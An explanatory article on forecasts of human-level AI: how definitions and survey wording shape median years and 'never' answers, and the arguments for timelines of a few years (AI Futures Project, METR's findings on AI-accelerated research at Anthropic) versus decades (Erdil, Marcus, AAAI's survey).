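# When will human-level AI arrive? Soon, in decades or never, and how experts are asked for a median year

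## What is being forecast, and what "never" can mean

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 artificial intelligence (AI) researchers for the project *Interviews*. Gates had chosen 92 of them at random from the people who submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS and ICML, two of the field's main conferences. During the interviews, Gates described very general systems that could take over the jobs people now do, such as an AI chief executive or an AI scientist, and asked, "do you think this will ever happen, and if so when?" Most of the researchers said it would happen, about a fifth said it never would, and a few gave both answers in the same interview.

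Researchers have been forecasting human-level AI since at least 1972, when the AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists on when computers would show intelligence at adult human level (Müller and Bostrom, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). Surveys have since grown to thousands of respondents, and the answers still range from "it is already here" to "never". They differ partly because respondents disagree about machines, and partly because respondents are answering different questions, since neither "human-level AI" nor "never" has a fixed meaning.

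### What would have to exist

Human-level AI loosely means machines that match people across nearly all work. Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that people who talk about it are often vague about details that could matter a lot.

AI companies use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed definition. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) compares the companies' definitions. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Google DeepMind defines it as AI that is at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. Microsoft says many people see AGI as the point at which AI matches people at all tasks.

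Survey designers have often avoided the term. Müller and Bostrom, two philosophers who polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) so that the wording would not tie their questionnaire to any camp. They defined it as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". They later thought they should perhaps have explained "most", which could mean most professions on a list or the professions in which most people work.

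AI Impacts kept the term HLMI but defined it more strictly. In its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the point, such as sitting on a jury. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called this a very high bar and pointed out that it includes physical tasks as well as intellectual ones.

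Grace and colleagues asked other respondents about a different target, full automation of labour, meaning the point when someone could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. Jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task ought to be able to do every job, and Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what accounts for the gap.

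Careful readers misread these wordings too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey's wording for both targets includes the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

Other definitions deliberately exclude physical abilities. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel about a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches the cognitive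 range and skill of a well-educated adult. They score systems on ten mental abilities from the psychology of intelligence, each worth 10%, with 100% counting as AGI. GPT-4 got 27% and GPT-5 got 57%, and both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. Motor skills are excluded because the test is meant to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". They call their target "human-level AI", as opposed to "economy-level AI", which is a narrower use of the phrase than usual.

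Researchers disagree about whether a definition of human-level AI can fairly leave out physical abilities. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues hold that physical abilities make a system more general but are not required for generality. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that a definition limited to cognitive tasks seems to exclude things like walking, and so does not describe anything general.

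Suppose a company releases a system that does all desk work, from tax returns to theorem proving, better than any employee and for a tenth of the wage. But nobody can build a robot to fix a leaking pipe. Has human-level AI arrived?

| Definition | What it takes | Does the desk-work system qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, Grace and colleagues | Every task, better and more cheaply | No |
| Full automation of labour, Grace and colleagues | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | No |
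| HLMI, Müller and Bostrom | Most professions, as well as a typical human | Depends on what "most" counts |
| AGI, OpenAI | Most economically valuable work | Depends on how much of that work happens at desks |
| AGI, Google DeepMind | Most cognitive tasks | Yes |
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | Non-physical work, at up to five times the human cost | Yes |
| AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues | The mental range of a well-educated adult | Almost certainly |

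If a forecaster expects the desk-work system in 2032 and the plumbing robot, last of all, in 2050, she should tell the Forecasting Research Institute 2032 and AI Impacts 2050. Her answers would be eighteen years apart even though her views hadn't changed.

Under Grace and colleagues' wording, a machine that can do every task but costs more to run than a worker is also not HLMI. Cheaper chips could make it HLMI without its learning anything new. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticizes definitions of this kind for combining a claim about ability with the economics of deployment. The defence is that most people care about AGI because of its effect on work.

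Agreeing on a definition would not end the argument. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data still disagree widely about dates.

### A forecast is a curve, and the median year is one point on it

Few careful forecasters are confident in a single year. A full forecast gives, for every year *t*, the probability *F(t)* that human-level AI has arrived by then. *F(t)* can rise or stay flat but never fall, since anything that arrives by 2040 has also arrived by 2050. A person's median year is the first year in which *F(t)* reaches 50%. It may not be the year she thinks most likely, and it doesn't measure how sure she is.

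Two invented forecasters show how much the median can hide:

| Chance of arrival by | 2030 | 2035 | 2045 | 2070 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Ben | 35% | 45% | 50% | 55% | 60% |

Anna and Ben both have a median year of 2045. But Ben thinks there is a better than one-in-three chance that human-level AI arrives by 2030, and a 40% chance that it still hasn't arrived by the end of 2100. Anna would be surprised by either outcome. A government that heard only their medians would think they agreed.

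Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, advises against reporting only the 50% year for a similar reason. When he reanalysed the 2023 survey, combining the answers on tasks with those on occupations, the forecast probability reached 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. If only two numbers can be reported, he prefers the 20% and 80% years.

### Three things people mean by "never"

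"Never" can mean that human-level AI is impossible. On this view, no machine could do what people do, no matter who built it or how long they took, perhaps because human thought depends on something a machine cannot have. Slow progress does not prove this, since something can remain very difficult for a long time and still be possible.

A person can also accept that such a machine is possible but doubt that human beings are clever enough to make one. Brains exist, so some arrangement of matter can produce human intelligence, but people may never work out how to build another. At AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, the organisers asked participants when people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate thought. Müller and Bostrom report that 19 of the 89 who replied chose "never (we will never understand enough)". The poll is old, and it was about understanding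 the brain, while today's AI systems are built largely without that understanding.

Someone might also think that people could build the machine but never will, because a law might forbid it or, as one argument goes, because human workers would be cheaper. Her answer to a questionnaire should depend on its wording. If she expects a worldwide ban, she should still give Grace and colleagues a year, because they ask about feasibility and tell respondents to disregard adoption. But she should answer "never" to the Forecasting Research Institute, which requires a commercially available system. If her reason is running costs, she should answer "never" to both, because a machine that costs more than a worker also fails Grace and colleagues' test.

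War or social collapse could also stop the research permanently. Grace and colleagues ruled that out for HLMI by telling respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", but they gave no such instruction for full automation of labour.

People who say "never" don't always make clear which of these they mean. The reason Gates heard most often was that the researcher could not see AGI coming from current progress. Someone who says this might believe that machines cannot think, might have a low opinion of human ingenuity, or might only think that present methods will not get there, which is compatible with success by other methods in 2090. When Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, 17.8% of respondents, about 30 people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Yet when the same respondents were asked for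 the year by which HLMI had a 10% chance of existing, only two ticked "never". Most of those 30 apparently did not mean that HLMI could not happen.

### A 40% chance, and no median year

A forecaster might give human-level AI a 10% chance by 2040, 20% by 2055, 30% by 2080 and 40% by 2150, and think that if people have not managed it by then, they never will. If a survey asks her for the year by which she gives it a 50% chance, she cannot name one, because her probability never rises above 40%. If the form has a "never" box, she has to tick it.

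But she still puts the odds of human-level AI arriving at two in five, and at one in five within about thirty years, which is more than enough to plan around. A "never" box records "my probability never reaches 50%" in the same way as "my probability is zero", even though the first is a much weaker claim.

Müller and Bostrom's form had a "never" box beside each of three probabilities. Two people ticked it for 10%, seven for 50% and 28 for 90%. At least 21 of the 28 who ticked it for 90% did not tick it for 50%, so they were doubtful about human-level AI but did not rule it out. Müller and Bostrom left every "never" out of their averages. That hardly matters for the 50% year, where 4.1% of respondents ticked the box. For the 90% year, 16.5% did, and counting their answers as later than everyone else's would make the group's median year later.

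The Forecasting Research Institute avoids the box by splitting the question in two. It first asks for the probability that most of its panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then for the year, supposing that this happens. In the spring of 2026 the median expert answered 80% to the first part and 2050 to the second. One person who gave both answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Her overall median would be the year by which she gave AGI a 62.5% chance of having arrived, supposing it arrives before 2100, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts' figures for that conditional chance were 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, which would put her median in the late 2050s.

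The same arithmetic gives even the doubter with the 40% ceiling a median year. Assuming human-level AI does arrive, her median year is 2055, when her original curve reaches 20%, half her ceiling. Quoting "2055" without that assumption would make her sound as if she expects human-level AI to arrive.

### The range of views in late 2026

Some people hold that human-level AI is already here, at least for mental work. Others, including leaders of the companies that build the most capable systems, expect AGI within about one to four years, as Sarma and colleagues noted early in 2026. Forecasts from prediction markets, and from models that project trends in computing power, centre on the 2030s. The typical expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thinks AGI is likely this century and, if it comes, expects it around 2050. Others don't expect every occupation to be automated until the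 next century, which is also when the 2023 survey's forecast for that target fell. Some people say never, because they think such a machine is impossible, doubt that anyone can work out how to make it, or expect that no one will think it worth the price.

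## The view that it is a few years away or already here

People who expect human-level AI within a few years start from how fast AI is improving now. Most of them forecast HLMI indirectly, by estimating when AI will be able to do the work of an AI company and expecting most other work to follow soon afterwards.

The most detailed forecasts of this kind come from the AI Futures Project, a group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after he left OpenAI. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, described one way that AI companies might get from the systems of that time to superhuman AI. The year in the title was the one the authors thought most likely, though many readers took it as a median. The authors' medians were somewhat later, because they also gave some probability to many later years.

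The argument has three premises:

1. AI will keep improving at about its recent rate or faster, because companies will keep adding computing power and finding better ways to train.
2. The skills that people measure, mainly writing software and doing AI research, are the ones that decide when AI can do everything else.
3. Once AI does much of the research, the remaining progress takes far less time than it would take people alone.

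### Why its holders accept the premises

On the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025, Kokotajlo used trends to argue that AGI was a few years away. He said the computing power companies use for training was growing roughly threefold a year. He also relied on a finding by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that the length of coding tasks AI could usually manage was doubling about every six months. That length, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person, had reached about an hour. A working month is about 167 hours, a little over seven doublings away, so on that trend AI would manage month-long tasks in 2029. Kokotajlo thought AI could probably automate AI research by then. His median year for AGI was also 2029, though he gave a 10–20% chance to a long plateau.

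AI companies can keep adding computing power only if someone pays for it, and so far customers have. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. More revenue lets them buy more computing power, which helps them make better models. But the AI Futures Project itself expects revenue growth to slow soon at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models and the fastest-growing of these companies.

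The second premise is more contentious. People who hold this view think that software and research skills are enough to start the process, because an AI doesn't need other skills, such as running a restaurant, to help build a better AI. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a process in which models that are good at coding and AI research help make the next generation of models, which are better at both.

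Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, shared the stage with Amodei and was less sure. He said coding and mathematics are easier to automate partly because people can check the output. A chemist may have to make a compound to check a prediction about it. Hassabis also thought there might be "one or two missing ingredients" in AI, such as the ability to come up with a good question or theory.

How much AI can do also depends on how reliable it has to be. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Redwood Research forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time at some easily checked software tasks that take a person years or decades. For 90% reliability, the forecast was more like hours or days. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI does much worse on the messy work inside OpenAI and Google than forecasts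 from benchmarks suggest. If he is right, the benchmark trends could continue for years without producing an automated researcher on schedule.

People who hold this view now have some evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. METR spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic and concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. Amodei had said in Davos that AI can't easily speed up some things, including chip manufacturing and the time a training run takes.

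Doubling the speed of research halves the time remaining, so work that would have taken ten years would still take five. To predict 2027, a forecaster has to believe that little work is left or that the speed-up will keep growing, and the AI Futures Project now believes both.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The group forecasts three events, and none of them is HLMI:

| Event | What has to be true |
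|---|---|
| Automated coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
| Superhuman AI researcher | An AI company would rather rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

An automated coder might be useless at law or nursing. An AI could count as top-expert-dominating without being able to fix a leaking pipe, so it could fail Grace and colleagues' test. Kokotajlo expects robots to close that gap quickly. He told Rodriguez that superintelligent AI could control robots much like today's prototypes, direct workers in converting car factories to make more of them, and coach unskilled workers over their phones in the meantime.

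In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that the length of tasks new models could complete had kept growing fast. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by one of these models, Claude Opus 4.6, that he reduced the length of the tasks he thought an automated coder would need to complete 80% of the time from three years to one.

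That change shows how much the forecast depended on a guess. Nobody knows what length of task an automated coder must be able to handle. So Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method in August that starts from how much AI speeds up software engineers. Call the current speed-up *u* and the speed-up at which AI becomes an automated coder *U*. They assume that *u* − 1, the part due to AI, doubles every *d* months. The wait in months is then:

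*d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo's median guesses were that AI already made engineers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain would have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in the spring of 2028.

If AI instead made engineers only 1.04 times as fast, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure, the wait would be about 44 months and the answer would move to the spring of 2030. If the gain also doubled only once a year, the answer would be 2035. The answer therefore depends heavily on the doubling time, for which the evidence is weak. Anthropic's staff reported a median speed-up of 1.25 in one survey and an average of 4 in another seven months later, but the first survey covered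 only heavy users of its coding tool. Self-reports can also be badly wrong. In an earlier METR study, experienced programmers thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time than the surveys implied, partly out of deference to other researchers.

METR's investigation of Anthropic then led the whole group to forecast earlier dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's estimates that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, although Lifland's median had been about 2030 only a short time before. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and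 65%.

They checked the new date in several ways. Extending recent gains in AI's "research taste" (its judgement about which experiments are worth running) gave the second half of 2027. Extending the speed-ups reported by staff gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027.

These results are less independent than they look, because several rely on Anthropic's own figures or on METR's reading of them. In August, Kokotajlo was struck that three methods gave nearly the same date for the automated coder, and he took this as a reason for more confidence. Within three months, the group was trying to explain why its model had been so wrong. Progress had been faster than the model predicted, which makes an early date more likely, but such a large error means the model could also be wrong in the other direction. Lifland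 and colleagues warn that they published in a hurry and may have made mistakes.

Their dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. They want companies and governments to slow it down, so 2027 is a conditional forecast, and the date they actually expect could be later.

### What laboratory leaders and others expect

Amodei said in 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 there would be a model that could do everything a person could, at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields. When the journalist Zanny Minton Beddoes asked him in Davos whether he stood by that, he said he didn't think the prediction would be "that far off". He thought models might be doing most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months. He could imagine the rest taking a few years after that, but found it very hard to see how it could take longer.

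Hassabis gave a 50% chance that a system with all human cognitive abilities would exist by the end of the decade, which puts his median year at about 2030. He had given the same forecast a year earlier and saw no reason to change it, despite what he called remarkable progress.

OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028 that can make progress in deep learning and in alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. This is a target rather than a forecast with a probability attached, and OpenAI could hit it without having anything that meets a survey's definition of human-level AI.

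Paul Christiano, who helped invent one of the main techniques for training chatbots, gave three public lectures on the subject in November 2026. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he says AI will probably start improving much faster within a year or two, as it automates AI research. He thinks that could soon lead to billions of AI agents that outdo the best people at almost everything.

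Others who share the general view think the latest forecasts go too far. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a serious possibility. He also thinks METR's report should not have changed so many minds, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months.

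### The claim that it has already arrived

Early in 2026, Robin Pomeroy, who presents the World Economic Forum's podcast, suggested to a guest that chatbots already have general intelligence to some degree. He said that people can ask a chatbot any question and get an authoritative-sounding answer, and can also give it tasks.

His guest, Benjamin Larsen, works on AI safety at the Forum and leads its council on AGI. The council's working definition of AGI is a system that can do tasks requiring human-like thinking in a range of digital settings. Larsen agreed that some systems could already do this to some extent, but he doubted that they were general enough. A system that does well in one field may need a lot of engineering before it works in another, while people switch easily. He called today's AI "jagged" because it is far better than people at some things and surprisingly bad at others,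 such as remembering a conversation from five minutes ago.

Pomeroy points to the breadth of AI's abilities, and Larsen replies by pointing to the gaps. Breadth may be enough under a loose definition of human-level AI, but the gaps matter if AI must match people across all mental work. Under that stricter definition, the claim that it has already arrived is hard to reconcile with what METR found at Anthropic. METR's investigators had access to data on models more capable than any the company had released, yet they found human researchers still in charge and using AI mostly as an assistant. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised their conclusion this way: AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training new models on its own.

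If Anthropic had a system that matched its researchers at everything, those researchers would have little left to do. Even Lifland and colleagues, whose published timelines are among the shortest, give at least a 35% chance that AI will not match top experts across cognitive work before 2028.

### Do company leaders say "soon" because it pays?

The leaders of AI companies have an incentive to predict that AGI will arrive soon, because the prospect attracts investors and staff. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's report came out.

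Suppose a chief executive would predict AGI within a few years 95% of the time if it was that close, and 80% of the time if it wasn't. A listener who gave it a 30% chance before hearing the prediction should raise that to only about 34%. Company leaders' predictions therefore deserve little weight. But their incentives to make such predictions don't show that AGI is far off, since the listener's estimate should still rise slightly, and those incentives don't weaken evidence that other people can check.

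Some company researchers expect an automated coder by 2029. The AI Futures Project counts this as some evidence that one will arrive by then, because if none of them expected it, that would be a good reason to doubt it.

Amodei's motives are hard to infer from his recent behaviour. In September 2026 he called on the whole industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. That seems unlikely to help sell shares, but warning that a product is dangerously powerful can make it sound valuable.

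Several people with short forecasts have much less to gain. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, risking about $2 million in shares, according to the Turkish newspaper Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*. OpenAI later let him keep the shares, so he may still have some financial interest. He has also moved his forecast later in response to evidence, including during 2025. Lifland made his name as a forecaster and ranked first in a RAND forecasting programme, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Christiano is a less clear case because he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he speaks only for himself and thinks the industry should probably slow down now.

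Outsiders can have other reasons to favour early dates. The group that became famous for *AI 2027* would lose credibility if human-level AI didn't arrive for twenty years, and people who want urgent regulation can use early forecasts to argue for it.

The outsiders also depend on the companies for their evidence. METR is independent, but it worked from data and interviews that Anthropic provided. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, but he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the biggest reason for their move to 2027, so if Anthropic's figures exaggerate its progress,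 their forecast is probably too early.

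## The view that it is decades away

People who expect human-level AI to take decades mostly accept that AI is improving fast at code and mathematics. They doubt that progress in those skills predicts progress in the rest of human work, or that automating AI research would quickly lead to AI that can do the rest. Some of them still expect faster progress than most people do. Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, estimated in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) that the full automation of remote work was about 20 years away, and remarked that most people in the world would consider that aggressive.

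### Abilities that evolution spent longest on

Computers could beat people at arithmetic long before a robot could fold a shirt. This pattern is called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. The usual explanation is that sight and movement improved over hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while there was almost no time for algebra to improve in the same way, so people are close to the limit at seeing and moving but easy to beat at algebra.

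In *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*, a March 2025 Epoch AI podcast, Erdil debated his colleague Matthew Barnett and gave a rough test for which abilities will be easy or hard for machines. Chess programs needed about 100,000 times more computing power to go from club player to world champion, counting software improvements as extra computing power. Human brains differ from each other by far less than that, so Erdil argues that evolution can't have selected strongly for chess, which left machines plenty of room to overtake people. But almost anyone can assemble flat-pack furniture, which suggests that evolution did select for the skills involved and that they will be hard to automate. Erdil accepts that the test has exceptions.

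He cares most about agency, the ability to carry out a plan, notice when it has gone wrong and change it. Employers rarely test for it because nearly every applicant has it. He described a puzzle in which one of ten files contains a password worth $3, and opening a file costs $1. Finding the password takes about five tries on average, so the sensible choice is not to play. The models usually played and lost money. Anthropic's Claude could probably have told a human player how to get out of a cave in a Pokémon game, but it took about 72 hours to get out itself.

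Erdil's examples came from the models of early 2025. He said he would change his mind if he saw rapid progress on tasks like these, especially in games for which the model had never read a guide. Models have since become much better at unfamiliar games, so his examples are weaker evidence than when he gave them.

### The debate at Epoch AI

Barnett thought he and Erdil probably had the earliest and latest forecasts at Epoch AI. They mainly compared dates for economic growth, because both found "AGI" too vague to be useful.

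| Event | Erdil | Barnett |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth above 5% a year for a couple of years running | About 35 years | 10–15 years |
| Economic growth above 30% a year | No current figure | About 20 years, perhaps slightly more |
| AI that could do any job that people could do remotely | About 30 years | No figure |
| AI on a par with the human brain by 2030 | About a 15% chance | A higher chance |

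None of these is a forecast of HLMI. Growth could pass 5% while there are still many jobs AI can't do, and HLMI could exist for years without producing 30% growth. Barnett was only 70–80% sure that a cheap system as good as people at everything would lead to growth that fast.

Erdil's median was late, but he thought the next five years were more likely to bring the change than any later five-year period, because computing power was growing so quickly. If it didn't happen then, he thought it could take a very long time.

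Barnett argued for an earlier date because AI had been mastering one area after another. It had mastered games such as Go in the late 2010s and ordinary language in the early 2020s, and it was mastering mathematics as they spoke. Barnett thought 10 to 15 years was about right if only three or four areas were left.

Erdil and Barnett agreed that those three areas had taken roughly a billionfold increase in computing power, or nine factors of ten. Erdil expected only a little over three more factors of ten by 2030, enough for one more area at the same rate. After that, computing power would have to grow more slowly. He also suspected that many more areas were left, because people tend to notice what AI is missing only after it has learned something else. Somebody in 2010 could also have believed that only one or two problems remained.

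Barnett and Erdil disagreed most about transfer, meaning how far training on one kind of task improves performance on others. Barnett had been surprised by how well language models handled conversations unlike anything in their training data, and he expected more such surprises. Erdil pointed out that models had learned a vast amount of mathematics and could solve hard problems, but this didn't seem to have made them original, since he had never seen one come up with an interesting new definition.

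Even so, Erdil thought the problem of agency might have a simple solution. He was more than 80% confident that a trillion tokens (small chunks of text) recording models making and carrying out plans could be enough to fix it. Nobody had that data, and he didn't know what it would cost to produce. Barnett suggested using recordings of people at work to get models started, then letting the models practise and learn from their successes, which Erdil called the most promising way he could see. A cheap way to produce the data could therefore bring his forecast date much closer.

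Neither man accepted the idea that a data centre full of genius researchers would transform the world by itself. Erdil argued that research runs into limits that extra intelligence can't remove. For much of the 2010s, many AI researchers used a design called the long short-term memory network, which almost nobody uses now. He doubted that any amount of thinking in 2010 could have shown which design would win, because finding out required experiments that needed computing power. In his essay he gives only about a 10% chance that, within the next decade, AI software will start improving ten times as fast for at least a few months without a large increase in computing power.

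METR's later investigation of Anthropic is evidence against part of this view. Erdil did not expect AI to speed up its own development much until it had automated a large part of the economy. METR found that AI had already doubled the pace of AI development at Anthropic, although this is still far from the tenfold jump that Erdil thinks unlikely.

### Where Erdil had been too cautious

In November 2023, Erdil took part in a similar debate with Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra, another researcher who forecasts AI. In 2025, he thought he had been too pessimistic about mathematics. AI now seemed likely to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in about half the time he had expected.

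He had also said it might take ten years for the leading AI companies to earn $30–100 billion a year. By 2025, he expected that to happen in 2028 or 2029. He gave this mistake more weight because he thought revenue was a better sign of usefulness than skill at competition problems. Partly as a result, he cut his median for AI that could do any remote job from 40 years to 30.

Barnett asked Erdil why he didn't revise his forecast further. A forecaster whose revisions always go in the same direction can predict the next one and ought to make it now. Erdil replied that he hadn't revised his forecast often enough to show a bias, although he recalled that he might have guessed 200 years for 30% growth before he knew much about AI. A month after the podcast came out, his essay gave a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work, ten years sooner than he had just given for AI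 that was merely able to do the work.

### How a revenue trend becomes twenty years

In his essay, Erdil bases his date partly on revenue. He estimates that people earn about $20 trillion a year worldwide for work that can be done remotely, and he uses that figure as the revenue to expect once all of it is automated. If the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, kept growing exponentially, it would reach that level in seven or eight years.

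Erdil expects revenue growth to slow first. Internet companies' combined revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s and grew about a tenth as fast after the dotcom crash. In the forecast he finds most plausible, the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

Suppose revenue has to double seven times and the first doubling takes a year. Without a slowdown, all seven take seven years. If growth slows by 30% with each doubling, they take about 26 years, but if it slows by 10%, they take about ten. A mild slowdown adds only about three years, so Erdil is wrong to write that any slowdown would mean waiting decades and that the exact figure therefore doesn't matter much.

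Todd's figures show that the growth of AI companies' revenue has so far sped up instead. Erdil made his forecasts before most of that growth. They could still turn out right if a crash like the one in 2000 is coming, but the trend in revenue, the measure he trusts most, has been evidence against them.

Erdil reaches a similar date by looking at computing power. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about 1,000 times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at tasks such as researching a report. He concludes that AI will at first need at least as much computing power as a human brain to do the hardest remote work. He puts the brain at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 were equivalent to about four million brains. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate and the world spends $10 trillion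 a year on them, in 20 years it could have about ten times the computing power of all human brains combined.

This second calculation, however, is about when AI could do more work than the whole human population. Human-level AI could exist much earlier. Under Grace and colleagues' wording, AI would count as human-level even if there were only enough chips to replace a few million people, as long as each machine could do the work for less than a person's wage.

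### Something missing from present methods

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, thinks making current systems larger won't produce AGI. In 2022 he wrote that the measures that improved with scale, such as how well a model predicts the next word, did not capture real understanding. He also said the "scaling laws" behind the industry's plans were only observed trends, which could stop.

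In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) argued that this had started to happen. Elon Musk's company had trained Grok 3 with 15 times the computing power of Grok 2, but when Marcus tried the new model, it described an earthquake in Montana that never happened and couldn't label the parts of a bicycle. Marcus expected newer "reasoning" models, which spend longer on each answer, to help mostly with mathematics and code, where companies can generate huge numbers of problems with checkable answers. He thought AGI was increasingly unlikely in the near term and would probably need new ideas, but he didn't say when anyone would have them.

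Yann LeCun, then Meta's head of AI, was among those who publicly mocked Marcus in 2022, but the two now agree about language models. LeCun thinks a system that learns mainly from text can't properly understand the physical world. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a society of AI researchers, makes a version of this argument in a report on the future of the field. AAAI (2025) notes that writers leave out the everyday knowledge they assume readers share, and argues that a robot can acquire it only by acting in the world.

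One reply is that arguments from what AI can't do tend to go out of date. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* cites a well-known 2013 study of automation, which assumed that programmers would have to plan for every contingency. AI systems then learned to work without such plans. LeCun used to ask what would happen to one object if somebody moved another, and Erdil notes that models have steadily improved at such questions. But he adds that this didn't transform the economy, so physical common sense can't have been the only thing missing.

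A second reply is that companies can change their methods. They added reasoning to their models when making them larger began to bring smaller gains, and they can add something else next. Hassabis also thinks something may be missing, yet his median year is about 2030. To conclude that human-level AI is decades away, Marcus and LeCun would also need a reason to think the missing part will take decades to find.

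### What 76% of AAAI's respondents said

AAAI also asked its members and the wider community around it how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The question was broader than the headline suggests, since it covered all current approaches and not only language models.

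The survey had 475 respondents, about a fifth of them students. Two thirds worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, so the people building the largest models were at most a small part of the sample. Just over half of the respondents were in North America. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered those on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other AI with a body, so the 76% may well be a share of a group much smaller than 475.

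Many of these researchers seem to think that today's AI is missing symbolic techniques, which use explicit rules and logic. About 62% of those who answered the question on reasoning thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. Today's leading models mostly learn patterns from data instead.

The respondents behind the 76% figure weren't asked for a date, although the figure is often used as evidence that AGI is far away. Three researchers could all tick "very unlikely" even if one expects a new method to produce AGI in 2031, another expects AGI in 2080, and the third thinks it is impossible. A fourth who believes present methods will produce AGI after 40 more years of scaling would tick "likely" and count among the optimists, even though her date is later than the first researcher's. The phrase "current AI approaches" in the question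 also referred to the methods of 2024 or early 2025, and companies have kept changing their methods since then.

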